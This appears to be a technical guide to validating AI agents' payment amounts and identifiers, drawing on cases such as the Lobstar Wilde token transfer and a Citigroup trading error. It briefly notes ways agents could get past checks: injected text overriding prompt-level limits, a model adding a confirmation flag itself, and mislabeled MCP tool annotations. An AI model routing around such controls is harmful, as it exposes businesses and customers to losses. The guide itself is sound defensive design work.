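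In the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment provider. Chargeflow reports that providers usually bear the loss on unauthorised payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It is not yet settled whether the consent a customer gave an agent covers a mistaken purchase. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, the Treasury asked whether the liability rules need to change. It had not published a response by mid-November.

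The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would let consumers choose whether an agent confirms every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. Consumers who chose no confirmation would still keep their consumer rights. The proposal isn't law, and Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would do little for a mistaken bank transfer.

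The least settled dispute is between users and the companies that provide their agents. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user didn't ask for a workable connection because nobody would think to. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, from another law firm, also leaves open how courts will apply product liability and agency law to AI.

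In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines an agent that loses $10,000 after misreading the parameters of a currency conversion, and concludes that nobody currently has to repay the user. That conclusion is too broad for card purchases, where a dispute may move the loss to the merchant. It is more accurate for wires and, if Goodwin is right, debit payments.

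A business that runs its own agent has less protection. The kettle shop sent its refund itself, so consumer rules won't return the €73.50 it overpaid, and it has to ask the customer for the money. If a company provides shopping agents to consumers, its users or the merchants may absorb most of the losses. Its expected-loss estimate should still include their losses, both for their sake and because courts haven't decided who will end up paying.

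### Labels that mark a tool as risky

A developer who connects an agent to another company's tools may not know which tools can do lasting damage. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label each tool with annotations. A March post about these annotations describes four true-or-false hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

`destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool's changes can destroy something or only add to it. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. If a connection drops after a refund request, the agent's software can't tell whether the refund went through, and sending the request again might pay the customer twice. The other two hints indicate whether a tool only reads data and whether it deals with outside parties. An agent's software could run a read-only tool automatically and show a warning before a destructive one.

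If a server doesn't label a tool, the defaults are that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Many servers omit the labels, and the software that connects to them varies in how strictly it applies these defaults.

The specification requires an agent's software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's owner writes them and the protocol doesn't ensure they are accurate. A malicious server could label a file-deletion tool as read-only so that the agent's software skips the confirmation. The default settings are already the most cautious, so a label can only relax precautions, and one from an unknown server is useless as a safety signal.

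During the design of the Model Context Protocol, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how software could use a tool label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted software to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call the labels hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the protocol's documentation for C# developers, is stricter and says never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

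Even an accurate label is of limited use for ranking fields, because it describes the tool and not the values in a particular request. `delete_volume` has the same label whether the target is an empty test disk or the customer database. A refund tool could correctly be labeled `destructiveHint: false`, because it adds a refund record and deletes nothing, even though the shop may never get the money back. A working group on the labels plans to discuss whether software should evaluate some of them when a call is made, which might allow a label to depend on the environment or the amount. For now, a company needs its own rules for those fields.

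## How should a payment amount be checked?

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger about 52 million cryptocurrency tokens instead of roughly $300 worth. The stranger had replied to one of its posts on X, saying his uncle needed 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency, worth about $320 in total) to treat a tetanus infection. The agent's owner, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and permission to spend the money as it liked, and it regularly made small gifts to people who begged. The gift was therefore within its permissions, and only the amount was wrong.

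In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the mistake to a crash. An overlong tool name had made the agent's session unusable, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned to buy LOBSTAR, a token that strangers had created in its name, and pass the tokens on, but not that its wallet already held 5% of all LOBSTAR, a gift from the token's creators. The agent bought about $300 worth, read the wallet's balance, treated all 52 million tokens as the purchase and sent them. Reading the balance again would not have helped, because the balance was correct but was the wrong amount to send.

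Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, reports that an agent that should have sent 52,439 tokens sent 52,439,283, about a thousand times as many. One X user thought the agent had misread the token's decimal places. This is an easy mistake to make on Solana, where the number of decimal places varies by token. SOL has nine and many other tokens have six, so code that assumes nine for a six-place token inflates the amount a thousandfold.

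Pash's account fits the facts better. The transfer sent all the LOBSTAR in the wallet, and a decimal error would have done that only by coincidence. Also, 52,439 looks like the amount sent with its last three digits cut off. At that day's price, 52,439 LOBSTAR was worth about $440, more than the stranger asked for.

Pash puts the loss at roughly $450,000, Chloe at $440,000 and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000. These figures value every token at the market price, but nobody could have sold so many at once at that price. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor. The price then rose with the publicity, and the same tokens were later worth almost $550,000.

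Two simple checks would have stopped the transfer on either account of what happened. A cap of, say, $500 per gift would have blocked it whether the tokens were worth $450,000 or $40,000. Comparing the request with the purchase would also have worked, because $300 bought roughly 36,000 tokens and the request was for more than 1,400 times as many. Both checks have to be run on the number sent to the network. If the decimal error arose in code that ran after the check, the check would have been run on 52,439, which looks harmless.

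### Compute the amount where possible

The safest amount is one that the model never writes. The refund function in the kettle example has an `amount` field, but the shop could offer this one instead:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "ord_1047",
    "line_item": 1,
    "reason": "damaged"
  }
}
```

The shop's code looks up what the customer paid for the first item on the order, €38.50, and sends 3850 to the payment processor. The model can still pick the wrong item, but an order with three items allows only three single-item refunds, which are unlikely to include 38 cents or €3,850.

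The code should use the price the customer paid, not the price in the catalogue. If another customer bought the same kettle with a 10% voucher, the right refund is €34.65. Delivery charges and taxes need rules too, but the shop can write those rules once and test them, instead of relying on the model to apply them in every conversation.

The same design would have suited Lobstar Wilde. A function that takes a purchase ID and a recipient address could have transferred exactly the quantity on the purchase record, so the wallet's balance would not have affected the size of the gift.

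Some amounts involve a choice, such as a partial refund for a customer who agrees to keep a scratched kettle. The shop can let the model choose from a few fixed percentages and have code calculate the refund. For other payments, such as a supplier's invoice that arrives as a PDF, the model may have to read or propose the number itself. The remaining checks matter most for these payments, but they are also worth running on computed amounts, because code and order records can contain errors.

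### Fix the unit

Many payment APIs express amounts in a currency's smallest unit. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of a protocol for payments made by agents, the confirmation screen shows "USD 150.00", while the payment data contains the amount 15000.

A developer who thinks in dollars might write the rule `amount < 500` for this field, which is in cents. The rule blocks the rabbit. It allows an amount of 150, but that is only $1.50, and the largest payment it allows is $4.99. Someone will probably notice on the first day, because nearly every genuine payment will fail.

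The reverse mistake is harder to notice. If the API counts in whole dollars and the developer writes the $500 limit in cents, as `amount < 50000`, every genuine payment goes through, but so does a mistaken payment of $49,999.

Besides the yen, which has no cents, there are currencies with more decimal places, such as the Kuwaiti dinar, which divides into a thousand.

| `amount` | US dollars | Japanese yen | Kuwaiti dinars |
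|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $1.50 | ¥150 | 0.150 |
| 15000 | $150.00 | ¥15,000 | 15.000 |

Code that always multiplies the amount by 100 turns a refund of ¥3,850 into one of ¥385,000, because yen amounts have no decimal places. ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes, lists the number of decimal places for each currency, but developers should also check the provider's documentation, because some providers treat particular currencies differently.

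A few habits prevent most of these errors. The field's name can include the unit, as in `amount_cents`, or `amount_minor_units` if the shop takes several currencies. One function should do all the conversions, using decimal arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, 4.35 × 100 comes out as 434.99999999999994, and a program that drops the fraction will refund €4.34. The validator should have a separate limit for each currency and reject any currency without one.

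If a person has to approve the payment, the price on the screen should be generated from the amount the software will send. In the AP2 example, the displayed price and the amount in the payment data are separate values. If the software filled them in independently, a customer could approve "USD 150.00" while the payment data contained 1500000, which is $15,000.

### Compare the amount with a record

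Once the unit is right, the validator can compare the amount with what the shop's records allow. For a refund, the limit is:

refundable amount = original charge − earlier refunds − refunds in progress

This catches the outdated kettle refund, in which the model asks for 3850 after a colleague has refunded €20.00 by hand.

Payment processors generally refuse to refund more than the original charge, but their records usually cover only the payment as a whole. Here, the processor has a record of a €112.00 charge and a €20.00 refund, so it would allow a further refund of up to €92.00. Only the shop's records show how much of that is for the kettle.

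The validator can set a maximum amount or require an exact match. A maximum prevents overpayments, but it would allow a refund that is too small, such as 38 cents. When a customer returns a whole item with no earlier partial refund, the refund should equal the price paid, so the validator can require an exact match.

A company that pays suppliers can compare an invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. A trading agent can compare a transfer with the preceding purchase, or with the change in balance from before that purchase to after it. If no such record exists, the validator can compare a payment with earlier ones to the same payee. This is weaker evidence, because a new supplier has no history and a genuine bill may be unusually large.

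The validator should look up the original charge itself, from a record that is independent of the model. If the model supplies both `amount` and `original_charge`, it can get both wrong in the same way, and the comparison will pass. If the lookup fails or returns an empty value, the validator should refuse the request, which is called *failing closed*.

### Cap each request

A cap on each request limits the damage from an error that every other check has missed. An incorrect amount can still be under the cap, so the comparison with the order is still needed to catch a refund of €112.00 that should have been €38.50.

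The shop can base the cap on its past refunds. Suppose 990 of the last 1,000 refunds were below €150 and the largest was €420. With a single cap of €150, the validator would have refused about ten correct refunds. With a cap of €420, it would have refused none, but it would also allow mistaken refunds of up to €420.

Two thresholds avoid most of this trade-off. The agent could issue refunds of up to €150 on its own, a person could approve those between €150 and €500, and the validator could refuse anything larger. According to Chloe, some developers of cryptocurrency agents similarly let the agents make small transfers alone but require several signatures or a waiting period for larger ones.

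The cap has to be in code that the model can't change, either in the function itself or in a gateway rule that limits refunds. An instruction to the model such as "never refund more than €500" will probably work most of the time, but it offers little protection if injected text contradicts it, because both are only text in the model's input.

### Should a limit warn or refuse?

Software for human staff often responds to an unusual amount with a warning that the user can dismiss. A trading error at Citigroup's London firm on 2 May 2022 shows how this can go wrong. AI had no part in the error, but the order passed through nearly every kind of check described so far. The details come from penalty notices by the UK's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

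A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity, counted in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

The trader did check the total. The screen was supposed to calculate it by multiplying the quantity by the index price, but the price data was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead and showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. If the software had shown no total when the price was missing, the trader would have had a reason to stop.

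A pop-up then listed 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of these as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest, all soft blocks, with one click on "Override soft warnings". One of them was a $100 million limit on the basket's total value. This was the right check for the mistake, but the alert couldn't display the total because it had no market data. A final confirmation screen did show the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

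| Stage | Effect on the $444 billion order |
|---|---|
| Soft blocks | Stopped nothing, because the trader overrode them |
| Hard blocks on single orders | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Stopped nothing |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | Ended the rest about 15 minutes after entry |

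By the time the trader cancelled, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million on the error, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for weaknesses in its controls. Staff who were supposed to monitor trading had received 284 alerts about large orders but had not escalated them. The trader discovered the mistake in a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one.

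The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value, and the warnings stopped none of it. One incident can't show how often warnings work, because an order that a trader corrects after a warning doesn't appear in a penalty notice. But both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. The limit was $4 billion on the day of the error, and the London desk introduced the same one eleven days later.

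The level of a hard limit also matters. Citigroup's limit for a single order was $2 billion, while the average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000. The firm later cut the limit to $250 million, which is still high for this basket, but the same limit has to allow much larger trades.

The case for refusals is stronger for agents than for traders. Suppose a validator responds to a large refund with a message that the amount is unusual and that the agent should resend the request with `confirm: true`. The model may simply add the field as instructed. A warning is useful only if it goes to a person, and that person's approval has to reach the validator by a route the model can't use, such as a separate login.

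The warning should also be short. A support manager who sees "Refund €385.00 to the card used for order 1047; the customer paid €38.50 for this item" can spot the mistake in seconds, but will probably approve it if it is one of 40 similar messages that morning. A shop that sends many requests for approval should therefore first improve the checks that generate them.

### Cap the running total

Citigroup's limits on single orders let through 291 orders worth $196 billion in total. Similarly, if an agent has a limit of $500 per refund, forty refunds of $499 all pass, for a total of $19,960. This might happen because a customer has learned what to ask for, injected text has changed the agent's task, or the agent is stuck in a loop.

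The validator therefore needs a second limit on the total over a period, such as $1,000 a day. The company can base this limit on how much it could afford to lose before staff review the refunds. If they review refunds every weekday, the company could lose $3,000 between Friday morning and Monday morning with a limit of $1,000 a day. A limit that resets at midnight also allows $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after it. Applying the limit to the total over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

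A single limit on total refunds is rarely enough. A limit for the whole agent caps the company's losses, but one persistent customer could use it up and block everyone else's refunds. A limit per customer prevents this but does little against a fault that affects every conversation. Most shops will want both, along with a limit on the number of refunds per hour, which can reveal that the agent is stuck in a loop even when the amounts are tiny.

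Small amounts added up in a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. According to Help Net Security's article on the case, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The $50,000 was the company's bill for the calls, not payments made by the agent.

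This is roughly $3.30 per call, so a limit of $500 per request would never have applied. A running limit of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, or in little more than a minute if the calls were evenly spaced.

The agent's software has to keep this total itself, adding the expected cost of each call before making it, because cloud billing data arrives too late. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that the activity log of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, records a call within minutes, but the call's cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later. An alert based on spending would have arrived long after the loop ended. If the cost of a call isn't known in advance, the software can add the most the call could cost and correct the total afterwards.

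### Reserve the money before sending

Even a correct running total can fail to enforce a limit when two requests arrive together. Suppose the limit is $1,000, the agent has spent $600, and it requests two refunds of $300 each, either in one response or in two separate conversations. If two copies of the validator check the requests before either refund is recorded, each starts from $600 and calculates a new total of $900. Both requests pass, bringing the amount spent to $1,200.

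The solution is to check the limit and claim the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. In a database, one command can do both. With the amounts in cents, it might look like this:

```sql
UPDATE refund_budget
SET reserved = reserved + 30000
WHERE budget_id = 'support_agent'
  AND spent + reserved + 30000 <= 100000;
```

A typical database lets only one command at a time change this row. When the command for the first refund runs, $600 is spent and nothing is reserved, so the command succeeds and reserves $300. When the command for the second runs, $600 is spent and $300 is reserved. Another $300 would bring the total to $1,200, so the command changes nothing, and the software refuses the refund.

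If the refund succeeds, the software moves the $300 from `reserved` to `spent`. If the provider rejects the refund, the software releases the money. If the provider doesn't answer, the software should keep the reservation until it finds out what happened, because the refund may have gone through. This can temporarily block legitimate refunds, but releasing the money too early could let the agent exceed its limit.

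The same problem affects the refundable amount for an order. If two support conversations deal with the same broken kettle, the check in each may show that €38.50 is still refundable. The processor might accept both refunds because they total less than the €112.00 charge. The shop should therefore reserve the amount against the item as well as the agent's budget. Signed spending limits could have a similar weakness if nothing reduces them until a payment is complete.

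### Make retries safe

When a connection drops during a refund, the software needs a way to try again without paying the customer twice.

An *idempotency key* is a label that the software attaches to a request so that the provider can recognise repeats. The provider stores the key with the result of the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result instead of making another refund.

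This works only if both attempts have the same key, so the software should create the key rather than the model. A model that tries again after an error may write a new key, and the provider would then treat the second attempt as a separate refund. The model could also copy an old key from its context into a refund for another customer. Some providers would reject that request because its contents differ from the original request. Others might return the first customer's result, and the agent would then tell the second customer that a refund was on its way when nobody had sent one.

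The software should save the key with the pending refund before the first attempt and use it for every retry. If the agent's software reports a timeout to the model, the model may retry with another tool call. That retry may look like a new request, because a key based on the tool call's ID would be different.

Basing the key on the order number and the amount causes the opposite problem. A customer who ordered two identical kettles might report one broken on Monday and the other on Friday. Both refunds would have the same key, so the customer might receive only one. It is better to base the key on the shop's own record of the return, so that each approved return gets one key however many times the model sends the refund request. If the shop pays the refund in two parts, each part needs its own key.

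An idempotency key doesn't make the amount correct. If the model enters €112.00 instead of €38.50, the provider will refund €112.00 once. Providers may also delete keys after a day or so, so before retrying an older request, the software should check with the provider whether the first refund exists.

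## How should an identifier be checked?

Errors in an amount vary in size, so a cap limits the damage, but a wrong identifier points to a different thing altogether. Using `ord_1052` instead of `ord_1047` is no safer because the two look similar. The validator therefore has to compare an identifier with something else, such as a record, an owner or the user's description. This table applies the four tests to four common kinds of identifier.

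| Identifier | Form | Existence | Authority | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Pattern, perhaps with check digits | Look it up in the shop's records | The order belongs to the signed-in customer | The order contains the item the customer mentioned |
| Customer number | Pattern | Look it up in the shop's records | It is the number in the customer's session | Usually settled by the login |
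| Bank account | Length and check digits | Only the bank that holds the account can confirm it | It is on an approved list or comes from the original payment | The holder's name matches the payee the user named |
| Resource identifier | Prefix and length | Read the resource from the cloud host | The agent may act on this resource | The resource's record fits the task |

### Form: what check digits catch

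An IBAN (international bank account number) starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, which depend on all the other characters. Software can use them to detect a copying error without contacting a bank. Rosetta Code's *IBAN*, a collection of validation programs in many languages, uses the fictitious number GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. The check has three steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives `WEST12345698765432GB82`.
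2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E becomes 14 and so on, which gives `3214282912345698765432161182`.
3. Divide by 97 and keep the remainder. A valid IBAN leaves 1, as this one does.

If the account number ends in 33 instead of 32, the remainder is 28 and the check fails. The check detects any change to a single digit, because such a change alters the long number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never divisible by 97. It also detects any swap of two different neighbouring digits.

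A made-up IBAN with random characters in the right format has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing, because each of the 97 possible remainders is about equally likely. But the IBANs a model makes up aren't random. The model may reproduce a sample IBAN from documentation, which will pass because those samples were chosen to be valid.

Other format checks catch some of the remaining errors. Each country has a fixed IBAN length, which is 22 characters for the UK. *Validating IBAN*, documentation from the payments company Circle, also requires the IBAN's country code to match the bank's country when the request includes both. Some territories need an exception. For example, Guernsey's code, GG, counts as GB.

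Developers should use a tested library to calculate an IBAN's checksum and never leave the calculation to the model. Even the worked example in Tazapay's *IBAN Checksum Validation* contains an error: it starts with a valid British IBAN but prints two extra digits in the converted number. The page gives the remainder as 1, but dividing the printed number by 97 leaves 43.

Check digits can't show who owns an account. If an attacker replaces a supplier's IBAN on an invoice with the attacker's own, the new number passes every format and check-digit test because it belongs to a real account.

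Many resource identifiers have no check digits. A UUID, for example, is a string of 32 hexadecimal digits, most of them usually random. If the model miscopies a UUID, the result will usually be another well-formed UUID, so the system has to look it up to catch the error.

A lookup catches few errors in sequential order numbers, so a shop can add its own check digits. With the IBAN method, order 1047 becomes 104761. If the model swaps two digits and writes 107461, dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 82 instead of the required 1, so the validator rejects it, even if the shop also has an order 1074 (whose full number would be 107477).

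### Existence: a list from the real system

One way to check whether an identifier exists is to look it up after the model has written it. Another is to give the model a list of real identifiers and accept nothing else. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) compared such lists with free text in simulated factories. Chethan works for Siemens Digital Industries Software, which makes software for manufacturers.

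The work began with a failure during development. A user asked an agent for defect trends at "the bonding station" of an aircraft parts line. The station's identifier was `S4`, but the model wrote `BOND-1`, which didn't exist, so the database query returned an empty result. The agent treated the empty result as zero defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

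To measure how often this happened, Chethan built six configurations, one each for aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and drink, and warehousing. Each had the same 12 analysis tools and one question per tool, for a total of 72 questions. The questions used ordinary names such as "the bonding station", so the model had to work out the identifier. The model, the mid-sized Qwen3-32B, was set to choose the most probable token at every step.

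The model answered the same 72 questions under both conditions, making 72 tool calls in each. In one condition, the identifier fields accepted any text. In the other, they accepted only values from the factory's own configuration, such as `S1` to `S6`, and included information about what each value meant.

| | Free text | List from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 72 | 72 |
| Invented identifiers | 31 (43%) | 0 (0%) |
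| Correct results | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

The invention rate was between 33% and 50% in every configuration, so no single industry explains the result. According to the study's text, the 31 invented identifiers led to 27 empty results and four database errors. But its results table counts the 27 empty results separately from the 31, so it isn't clear how many invented identifiers failed without an error.

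If the questions were a random sample, a result of 31 out of 72 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 32% to 55%, and 0 out of 72 with a rate of up to about 5%. But Chethan wrote the questions to represent everyday use and left out ambiguous ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 5% upper limit hardly matters for invented identifiers, because the system refuses any value that isn't on the list. Chethan notes that the zero holds "by construction" for any model.

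The 5% is more relevant to the 72 correct results. A list ensures that the model picks a real station but not the right one, so a model that picks `S5` for the bonding station passes the check. The table implies that the model chose correctly all 72 times, but it might still choose wrongly in one case in 20. The choice was also fairly easy, since five configurations had six stations each and the sixth had 14. Chethan expects longer lists to work as well but didn't test any.

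Another limit of the study is that its only author also built the factories and judged the answers. It tested only one model, and a stronger one might invent far fewer identifiers. Chethan also concedes that a plain list of permitted values, without the extra information about each station, would probably have removed most of the errors. The baseline gave the model no help, whereas a team might put example identifiers in the prompt or let the model search for them. The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how often a well-designed agent invents identifiers, but the case for using a list doesn't depend on that figure.

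For refunds, the shop's code can build the list at the start of each request from the customer's own orders:

```json
"order_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["ord_1047", "ord_1052", "none_of_these"]
}
```

The model can choose the last value when the customer asks about an order from another shop. Without that value, constrained decoding would force it to pick a real order from this shop.

A list of 5,000 storage volumes is too long to use as the set of permitted identifiers. The agent can search first, and the software can then permit only the identifiers that the search returns. Whatever the length of the list, the validator should still read the record again just before the action is taken.

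The `BOND-1` case also shows how a lookup should fail. If a tool returns an empty list both when a station has no defects and when the station doesn't exist, the agent may confuse the two. An unknown identifier should always produce an error. Chethan's system lists the valid identifiers in the error so that the model can try again. That suits a defect report but not a deletion, because the model may guess on its second try and delete the wrong item.

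### Authority: whose record is it?

Suppose a customer signs in to the shop and asks for order 1048, which exists but belongs to a neighbour. If the server looks up the order by number alone, it will show the customer the neighbour's address.

*Broken object-level authorization* is a security flaw in which a server uses identifiers in the request to decide which records to open but doesn't check whether the user may open them. An attacker can then sign in as user A and read or change user B's data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, put the flaw first on its API list in 2019, as ADTmag's *API Security Project Identifies Top 10 Vulnerabilities* (2019) reports, and again in 2023. *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, calls it the most common and damaging API vulnerability.

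Agents make it easier to act on another customer's order by mistake because their requests usually carry the shop's own credential, which covers every order the shop has taken. The payment processor can't tell which customer is in the chat, so the shop's code has to check that the order belongs to that customer.

The simplest method is to make the owner part of the lookup, a pattern that Boot.dev, a site that teaches programming, recommends:

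```sql
SELECT *
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = :order_id
  AND customer_id = :session_customer_id;
```

If the order belongs to someone else, the database returns nothing, so the record never reaches the model and the model can't repeat it. The software should give the same "not found" answer whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to another customer. Otherwise, a customer could use the agent to find out which order numbers are real.

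This check works only if `session_customer_id` comes from a source the model can't influence. When a customer signs in, the server can issue a signed token containing the customer number, and any later change to the number makes the signature invalid. The agent's software should read the number from that token, and the refund function should have no `customer_id` field.

Suppose the function does take a customer number. A customer writes, "I'm asking for my wife. She's customer 8812, and her order is 1090." The model fills in both numbers, the validator finds that order 1090 belongs to customer 8812, and the shop refunds or discloses the order. The story might be true, or the customer might have found both numbers on a discarded parcel. Injected text could also supply them. The validator doesn't catch this because it checks the numbers only against each other, not against the identity of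 the signed-in user.

Some agents have no customer session. An agent that helps support staff runs under an employee's login, and that employee may deal with thousands of customers. The software can take the customer number from the support ticket the employee has open. Identifying the customer is harder for an agent that answers email, because anyone can write a customer number in an email and sender addresses can be forged. Such an agent should send the customer to a sign-in page before it discloses or refunds anything.

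The server has to check who owns an order when it carries out the request, even if the model was given a list of permitted orders. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that shows users a menu of their own invoices but fetches whichever invoice number it receives. An attacker can skip the menu and send another number. Similarly, the model's list doesn't limit which orders the server will act on. The list may also be out of date, or a bug may send the model another customer's list.

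Long random identifiers don't replace the check either, because they appear in emails, logs and web addresses. MITRE suggests digitally signing identifiers so that the server can detect tampering. The signature would also expose an identifier that the model had invented or miscopied, but a correct copy of the wrong identifier would still pass.

### Intent: does the name match the account?

A bank account number means little to the person paying, who usually knows the payee by name. In name matching, the payer supplies a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they belong together. The answer comes back before the payer approves the payment.

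The British version is Confirmation of Payee. It began in 2020 with six banking groups, according to Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee* (2025), although the regulator dates its introduction to 2019. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee reaches almost all transactions in the UK* reports that the regulator ordered nearly 400 firms to adopt it in October 2022. More than 320 organisations now offer the service and perform over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

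The European scheme, Verification of Payee, opened on 5 October 2025 and had more than 2,700 participants within six months, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026). The legal duty to offer the check took effect on 9 October. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* describes it as covering both ordinary and instant euro transfers.

The British regulator says that Confirmation of Payee, a name-matching service, has helped prevent fraud and misdirected payments, but it doesn't separate the service's effect from that of other measures. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined Britain's rules on reimbursing victims and publishing fraud data, not Confirmation of Payee. In France, the fraud rate on transfers rose in 2025, according to Banque de France's *OSMP Presentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026), but this is weak evidence about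 name matching because it was in force for less than three months of the year.

The most direct evidence is a February 2026 survey from Latvia, reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*. It found that 68% of the population had noticed the new check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. This would be about a third of the population, which seems high for genuine mistakes. Some people probably counted any mismatch warning as a mistake prevented, even if the account was right and they had only mistyped the name.

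Mismatches are common. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the country's banking association, gives these first results:

| Result | Share of checks in Luxembourg |
|---|---|
| Match | 60% |
| Close match | 19% |
| No match | 14% |
| Verification not possible | 7% |

Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of payee checks in France in the first month were full or partial matches, across 180 million transactions. Fraud is far too rare to explain the rest. Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists more ordinary causes, including companies that trade under several names, systems that shorten long names, and banks that apply different matching rules. In Luxembourg, a validator that accepted only full matches would refuse 40% of payments, nearly all of them presumably correct.

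An agent's software needs a rule for each result. A full match can proceed to the remaining checks. A close match should go to a person who can compare the two names, and a clear mismatch should stop the payment. If the check isn't possible, there is no evidence either way, so a first payment to that account should also go to a person. The bank may not enforce these rules. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* states that when customers upload payments as files, close matches and payments that couldn't be verified proceed automatically.

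The name must also come from a different source than the account number. Latvijas Banka describes a fraud in which the criminal keeps the name of a payee the victim knows and replaces only the account number. Name matching can catch this, but if the model copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, the criminal can put the name of the account's actual holder on the invoice, and the bank will report a match. The software should take the name from the company's supplier records or from the user's instruction.

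PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains that when the submitted name is a close match, the payee's bank returns the account holder's full name. A person can use it to decide whether to go ahead, but a model that sees it may resubmit the payment with the corrected name and get a full match. The software should lock the name before the first check so that the model can't change it.

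### Intent: records and short-lived handles

Orders and storage volumes have no equivalent of a payee name, but users describe them with phrases such as "the kettle" or "the volume left over from the test", which the validator can compare with the record.

The check can begin by requiring that the identifier came from a trusted lookup during the current task. The software keeps its own list of identifiers returned by the order system or the cloud host, and refuses any other. This rejects `vol_10aa`, the customer database named in a ticket comment, unless the agent's search for test volumes also returned it. A search for all volumes would include it, so the search should be as narrow as the task.

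This still doesn't catch the mix-up between the kettle in `ord_1047` and the coffee grinder in `ord_1052`, because the agent looked up both. One remedy is to add a field in which the model must quote the customer's own words for the item, for example "kettle". Code confirms that the customer wrote those words and then searches the order for them. Order 1052 contains no kettle, so the request fails. A customer who writes "the thing for boiling water" would also fail this comparison, so after a mismatch the agent should ask the customer a question instead of refusing.

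A *handle* makes the choice itself simpler. It is a short label that stands for a longer identifier during one session. OWASP's *Top 10 2013-A4-Insecure Direct Object References* (2013) gives the example of a menu that numbers a user's six resources from 1 to 6, while the server keeps the list of which database key each number represents. In the shop, the exchange would go like this:

1. The code fetches the signed-in customer's orders and stores the pairs A = `ord_1047` and B = `ord_1052`.
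2. The model sees "A: kettle and two other items, €112.00" and "B: coffee grinder, €64.00".
3. The model requests a refund for A.
4. The code replaces A with `ord_1047`, checks the owner again and continues.

The model no longer has to copy a long string, and it can't name an order outside the list. CodePath, which publishes guides for programmers, treats such indirect references as an addition to the authorization check, not a substitute for it. The reason is the same as for MITRE's invoice menu.

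Short handles such as A and B make errors rarer, but the software doesn't detect the ones that remain. If the model miscopies a character in a UUID, the lookup fails, but if it writes B instead of A, the lookup returns a real order that is the wrong one. A descriptive handle such as `kettle_order` may help, because a person who reviews the request can see at once what it refers to.

The software should also give each new entry a new letter and never reuse a handle within a conversation. Suppose the customer places a new order and the agent refreshes the list, so that A now refers to the new order. The old list is still in the model's context, so the model may still write A for the kettle. All handles should expire when the session ends.

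### What should happen when two records match?

Suppose the customer bought the same kettle in orders 1047 and 1066, and writes only that "the kettle" is broken. Both orders exist, belong to the customer and contain a kettle. No further check on the identifier can show which order the customer means, so the agent has to ask.

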